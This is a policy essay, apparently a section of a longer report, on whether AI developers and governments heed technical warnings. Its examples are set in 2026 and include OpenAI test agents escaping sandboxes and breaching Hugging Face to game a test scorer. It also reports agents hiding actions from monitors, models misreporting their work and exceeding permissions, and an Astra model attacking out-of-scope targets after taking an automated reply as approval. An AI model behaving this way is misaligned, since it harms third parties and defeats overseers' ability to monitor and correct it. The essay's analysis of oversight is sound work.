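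Reuters later reported that complaints about security dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Three of them said OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the isolated computer environments that limit what new models can reach while researchers test them. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now regularly reviews those tools.

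### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

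Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the agents already had answers to the test. They attacked mainly to learn how its automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

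OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages without permission, and agents reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
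| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an internal system to fail | The security team repaired the system, and testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led to an investigation | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found that its own agents were responsible |

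In late May there were still about six weeks to act, but the observation did not reach the people who needed it. On 27 June, with two weeks left, staff looked into the alert before letting the test continue. If they had reasons that addressed the alert, they heeded it but made a mistake. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signs "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published the same day, uses "should have" instead.

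OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning on many of its main training runs and on most of its internal programming work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done, and the version available in July might have missed more.

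### What the emails show about the cause

The emails show that at least two employees had noticed the kind of gap that OpenAI later admitted, and that executives received the warning. The executives did not heed it. They replied with a release date, which did not address whether monitoring was adequate.

It is much less clear that the executives' reply led to the break-in. The Times does not identify the models or tests discussed in the emails. The executives were talking about models with a release schedule, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part.

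Better monitoring might not have been enough either, because staff would still have had to act on an alert. If the monitors had a 90 per cent chance of raising an alert in time, and staff had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the test when they saw it, the chance of preventing the break-in would have been 45 per cent. The decision on 27 June shows that staff might well have let the test continue.

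Monitoring also would not have removed what led the agents to break out. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The executives' decision still looks poor given what they could have known then. Suppose a break-in does 100 times as much harm as it costs to monitor a set of tests, and monitoring averts half of that harm. Under the earlier decision rule, monitoring is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2 per cent. The chance could easily be higher than that in tests where models are told to hack and have fewer safeguards than the public version.

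### The training pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted its largest planned run only on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. One of Reuters' sources said the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

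OpenAI slowed down partly because of the attack and partly because it was worried about Astra's hacking skills and the speed of its own research. The pause was a substantial response, but smaller training runs and work on products continued throughout.

It also did not fix the problem completely. Another model got online during training on 20 September, and OpenAI again halted work on its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the strengthened sandboxes. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research also disclosed that, in a pilot review earlier that year, they had found a way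 for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

Anthropic had a similar experience. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, and on 31 August it announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation after receiving evidence that it was connected to the live internet. Both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning.

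### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a behaviour warning stopping a release. In some tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it overstepped its permissions without checking back for instructions. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The Times reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

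OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve its newest model only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A company that wanted credit for its caution would probably have announced the decision itself. The news also came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a new product.

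The decision fits what OpenAI promised after the sycophantic update of 2025, but the evidence was stronger this time. The 2025 testers relied on an impression, while the 2026 researchers had tests in which the model misreported its work. User ratings were also less persuasive as a counter-argument, because users may be satisfied with a false report that the work is finished.

Circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI shelved the model eight days after the September escape. At that point it had stopped training its most capable models, and state and federal officials were already asking about the attack on Hugging Face. It also had a new flagship to offer, GPT-6 Astra, which it had started selling less than four weeks earlier. Customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

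### Fears about unreleased models, November 2026

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

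Employees who understood the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought their executives did not understand how serious the risks had become. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

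Anthropic's delay is better evidence than a promise because an idle training schedule costs money. The spokesperson may have meant the delay until January that the company announced six days later. If so, it was a precaution, not a response to a particular warning, since Amodei said that no safety or security problem had prompted it.

The article shows that many people close to the work are worried, but not what share of them. Its two dozen sources could be a small minority, and some may not be employees. It also concerns decisions that executives had not yet made. This will be a case of ignored warnings only if a company releases one of these models without answering its staff's objections.

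Some people at the companies suggest keeping the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was already internal. Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Comparing the cases

The warning that stopped a release differed from the others in several ways at once.

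| Warning | Evidence | Who gave it | What acting on it would cost | Timing | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Complaints about too little time | Safety staff and other employees | A later launch | Before a public incident | Kept the date, with a fallback |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' impressions | Some expert testers | Holding back an update | Before a public incident | Launched, then reversed |
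| Monitoring emails, 2026 | A worry about a gap | Two employees | More monitoring and perhaps later launches | Months before the break-in | Kept to the schedule |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Test results | Researchers and safety staff | One launch, weeks after the last | After the break-in | Shelved the model |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Mostly worries, with some observations of models | Anonymous insiders | Sales of the strongest models | After the break-in | Release undecided |

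Five cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, but evidence from outside the table helps a little. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet over an ambiguous trial result long before the attack on Hugging Face. A company can therefore act on a measured result without a public incident to prompt it, at least when the result concerns biological weapons and the delay is short.

But good evidence is not always enough. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, at first wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report made no progress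 until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI says it took immediate action on flaws that outside researchers reported. If Wardle's account is right, a personal connection mattered even for a flaw that OpenAI's engineers could check, much as Meyer found it did for warnings of war.

The authority of the person giving a warning seems to matter most when the evidence is incomplete. Neither the testers in 2025 nor the employees who wrote the emails could stop a launch or a test. Access to OpenAI's board did not solve this. Staff had also taken security complaints to the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An engineer with the power to stop a run does not have to persuade an executive who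 wants to protect a launch.

Monitoring a few tests would have cost far less than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but according to the employees, executives did not order it. Cost is therefore at most a partial explanation. The executives may have feared that monitoring would delay several launches, or they may not have considered the damage a break-in could do.

Whether executives acted on warnings about security probably depended heavily on timing. Staff had complained for years, but OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work within weeks of the attack. The attack gave executives the proof that the complaints had lacked, but it also brought subpoenas and bad publicity, so it is hard to tell whether they were responding to the evidence or to the pressure.

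A company can get such proof before a real incident. In September, OpenAI had agents attack its own sandboxes, which turned a worry about security into a list of specific flaws. An employee who thinks monitoring is too weak could ask for a similar drill, in which staff stage a harmless escape and time how long it takes someone to notice and stop it. Executives would find a measured delay of eight days much harder to dismiss than an emailed warning.

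## Do governments act on technical warnings about AI?

Governments may be more willing than a company's executives to heed a technical warning, because they have no launch date to protect. But they have other priorities, such as economic growth and competition with China, and their AI advisers cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

### Who warns governments

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. It tests new models, often before release, and briefs ministers, but mostly leaves policy to them. When the institute published its first survey of AI capabilities in December 2025, the government stressed that the survey was not meant to recommend policy (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

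The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Independent scientists advise governments through the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts on early, weak evidence may impose useless or harmful measures, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. A government can ease the dilemma by starting with a measure that is easy to reverse, such as requiring developers to report incidents, and keeping a ban in reserve until it knows more.

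Company heads also warn governments directly. They know the most about unreleased models but profit from selling them. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave Astra a security task in a simulation and checked whether the model attacked software outside the task's scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the tests.

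The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

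The two percentages match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If the institute did run each model 48 times, the difference of 23 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 37. Astra was therefore very probably worse than Sol in this simulation, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The main weakness of the result is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently than it would on a real network. Robert Kirk, who leads the team responsible, still found the behaviour concerning. He explained that the model was unsure and also attacked targets "it stated were real" (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

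OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in Astra's system card, calling the model better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that this shows better behaviour in the settings OpenAI tested, but not that Astra will respect its limits everywhere. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

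Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured how often Astra misbehaved in ordinary work, while the institute measured what it did in a situation likely to prompt misbehavior. A government needs both figures, because a low rate can still produce many incidents. At OpenAI's rate of about 1 flag in 1,600 tasks, a million tasks would produce more than 600 flags.

### When OpenAI and ministers knew

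OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. The AI Security Institute published its own account of the tests on 28 September, but the finding was already public because Socket, a software security company, had described the evaluation in early September. The institute tested the model before release, so OpenAI could have known the result before the launch, but Help Net Security does not report when the company or ministers learned of it.

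The finding did not stop the launch, but it may have influenced the safeguards. The institute suggested that preventing harm might require monitoring and sandboxing as well as the classifiers, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was widely introducing monitoring for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had other reasons to do this after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

The institute's result was a good reason to ask OpenAI, before the launch, how often an attack would succeed with the classifiers on. The result did not show this, so it alone would not have justified blocking the launch, even if the British government had been able to.

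Government testers need outside checks too, because they can have trouble controlling models in their own tests. An agent acted outside its permissions during an AI Security Institute exercise that compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. The institute published an incident report and has since changed how it secures its evaluations.

### The network that was meant to last

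The institute got a faster response to its next warning. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

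| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded half the time would manage that in only about one of every 4,000 sets of 12 runs. The implications for real networks are less clear. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The models had no safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people defending it. One of the usual defences for Windows passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

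The institute published the result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model. It had shared the result with Burnham before he spoke about AI on 30 November. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

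The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their computers, responded the same day. It told them to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, take old systems offline and rehearse their response to an attack. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, admitted that the advice was more urgent but not new. He also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

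This was a sensible response to a measured capability. It cost the government very little and would also help against other companies' models. But it left all the work to possible victims and required nothing of OpenAI.

### The institute's letter to Burnham

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham, who asked it to publish the letter the next day. The institute told him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this remained highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also warned that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It said recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent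 months".

The letter was an explicit warning to someone with authority to act, though its main conclusion came without a probability.

Burnham plainly believed it. He repeated its conclusion to a committee of MPs that day, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for an international agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact:

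- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These are aims, and leaders would still have to agree on who checks a model and what happens if it fails. The institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact in November 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will be about six times what it is now by that date.

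The letter was only one reason for Burnham's response. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the G20 plan on 22 September, more than two months earlier. A cyberattack had also disabled online services at the Department for Work and Pensions the week before he spoke, and Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers. He ordered a review of every department's defences. As at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, the warning and the visible harm came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

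Most of Britain's domestic measures were defensive. The Budget had put another £500 million into AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham asked AI companies to be open and responsible and offered them the institute's help with testing, but he did not announce a power to delay a release.

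### Growth, China and distrust

Burnham also described AI as a way to "create good jobs and drive growth", and his cabinet committee must both unlock AI's opportunities and manage its dangers. These goals conflict when managing the dangers would mean delaying a useful model. The government can avoid choosing openly between them as long as the developer decides whether to delay.

American officials talk more about winning. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls the race "America's to win", and the Associated Press describes beating China as one of the president's top economic and security priorities. Rivalry can mean that a delay prevents less harm, but it does not make a warning less likely to be true. Rivalry is also a poor reason to neglect dangers from American models. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into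 a government website for health statistics and read non-public files.

Some officials distrust the companies that issue the warnings, as Sacks's accusation against Anthropic showed. Others seem to judge a company by whether it cooperates. The personal blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who told Axios in September that "we trust Anthropic" because it had "done what we asked". Two days later, a senior Pentagon official still called the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had given Anthropic that label in March, after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

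Neither official was discussing a test result. A government that trusts a company's warnings only while the company complies with its requests may dismiss a sound warning after an unrelated dispute. Independent testers could prevent this mistake, but the American centre has little money for testing.

### The accord and the midterm elections

In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes (*White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs*, September 2026). Amodei notes that the accord also advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

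The accord is voluntary, so it conflicts with Trump's refusal to slow AI less than it first appears to. A company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a promise but not the law, and the government would not have to stop anything. The accord could still make warnings harder to ignore, because an auditor who reports to a board committee does not have to persuade the managers planning a launch.

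The midterm elections on 3 November then gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. Future committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies. Some have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

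Investigations need only a majority, so Congress will probably be able to demand documents about ignored warnings. Passing a new law is much harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 more House votes. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

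### What the companies asked for

On 30 November, the day Burnham spoke to MPs, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on the whole industry.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles. First, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should have limits on how capable it becomes relative to people, though these could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, as its chief scientist had suggested.

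OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Shared standards would help with both problems. But OpenAI acknowledges, in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that interpreting them will require "some degree of judgment". If the developers exercise that judgement themselves, each will still decide whether its own launch may go ahead.

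Amodei has called for a power to block models, and he wants a federal law to include it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his other proposals, including risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent tests. He presents these proposals as a minimum. TheZvi notes that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state requirements. Amodei also rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first.

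Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics want much more regulation. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

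Both companies would benefit from rules that bind their rivals. That is a reason to check the details of their proposals, such as whether small developers could afford to comply, but not to reject the idea. A careful company gains most from common rules when careless rivals are taking its customers, which is also when society most needs such rules.

### Laws that turn warnings into duties

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

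The Act also gives technical warnings a formal route. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission may then open an evaluation, but it does not have to. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a warning could lead to the model's withdrawal after release. Withdrawal is of little use once the developer has published the model's weights.

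By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months. An investigation can easily take longer, so even an absence of fines would be weak evidence of how willing the Commission is to use these powers.

California's law protects the people who give warnings. Since January 2026, a large developer may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to a manager with authority over them, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what happened next.

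The law would protect an evaluator who took a serious warning to the attorney general, but it does not list journalists among the people staff can safely report to. That matters because many of the complaints about OpenAI's security became public through anonymous accounts to newspapers. The law's use is also hard to measure because employees who report a danger internally and keep their jobs may leave no public record, unlike those who are dismissed and sue.

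Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, so the requirement is still untested. An audit can show whether a company followed its own safety framework, and executives may take more care in rejecting a warning if they know an auditor will read their reasons. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace it could release about five more models before 2028.

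### Should a company decide alone?

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson praised the decision but argued that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Any developer profits from having the best model on the market, and a competitor may take advantage of a careful company's delay. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its models during testing, and Jackson writes that the company apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed their data. A government that relies on companies to report their own failures may learn of them too late to respond.

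OpenAI once held a similar view, arguing in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that decisions to deploy the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", though it did not know how to design that oversight.

There are good arguments against giving governments the power to block a model. A developer usually knows its model better than any official does, and it can repair a fault or reverse an update within days. A government could also abuse that power, for instance by threatening a company that refuses to supply the armed forces. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this is a practical concern.

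Officials may also be too cautious, because voters will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a useful product that arrived late. In the earlier worked example, the correct threshold for delaying release was a 12.5 per cent chance of harm, but an executive who counted only a quarter of the harm would use a threshold of 50 per cent. A regulator who counts only half the cost of delay will use 6.25 per cent. The executive would therefore wrongly release a model with a 17 per cent chance of harm, and the regulator would wrongly block one with a 7.5 per cent chance.

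Some releases can't be undone, whereas a regulator can lift a mistaken block. This favours letting governments delay the most capable models, provided that they have to give reasons, meet a deadline and face a court if the company objects. The argument for government control is much weaker for ordinary models, because a bad release can usually be reversed.

A more modest rule would let an official tester send its findings to a company before a launch and require a written answer, while leaving the release decision to the company. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain by 3 September why GPT-6 Astra, which attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, was safe to release with its classifiers on. The institute could then have published OpenAI's answer with its own result, and customers could have read both before giving the model access to their systems.
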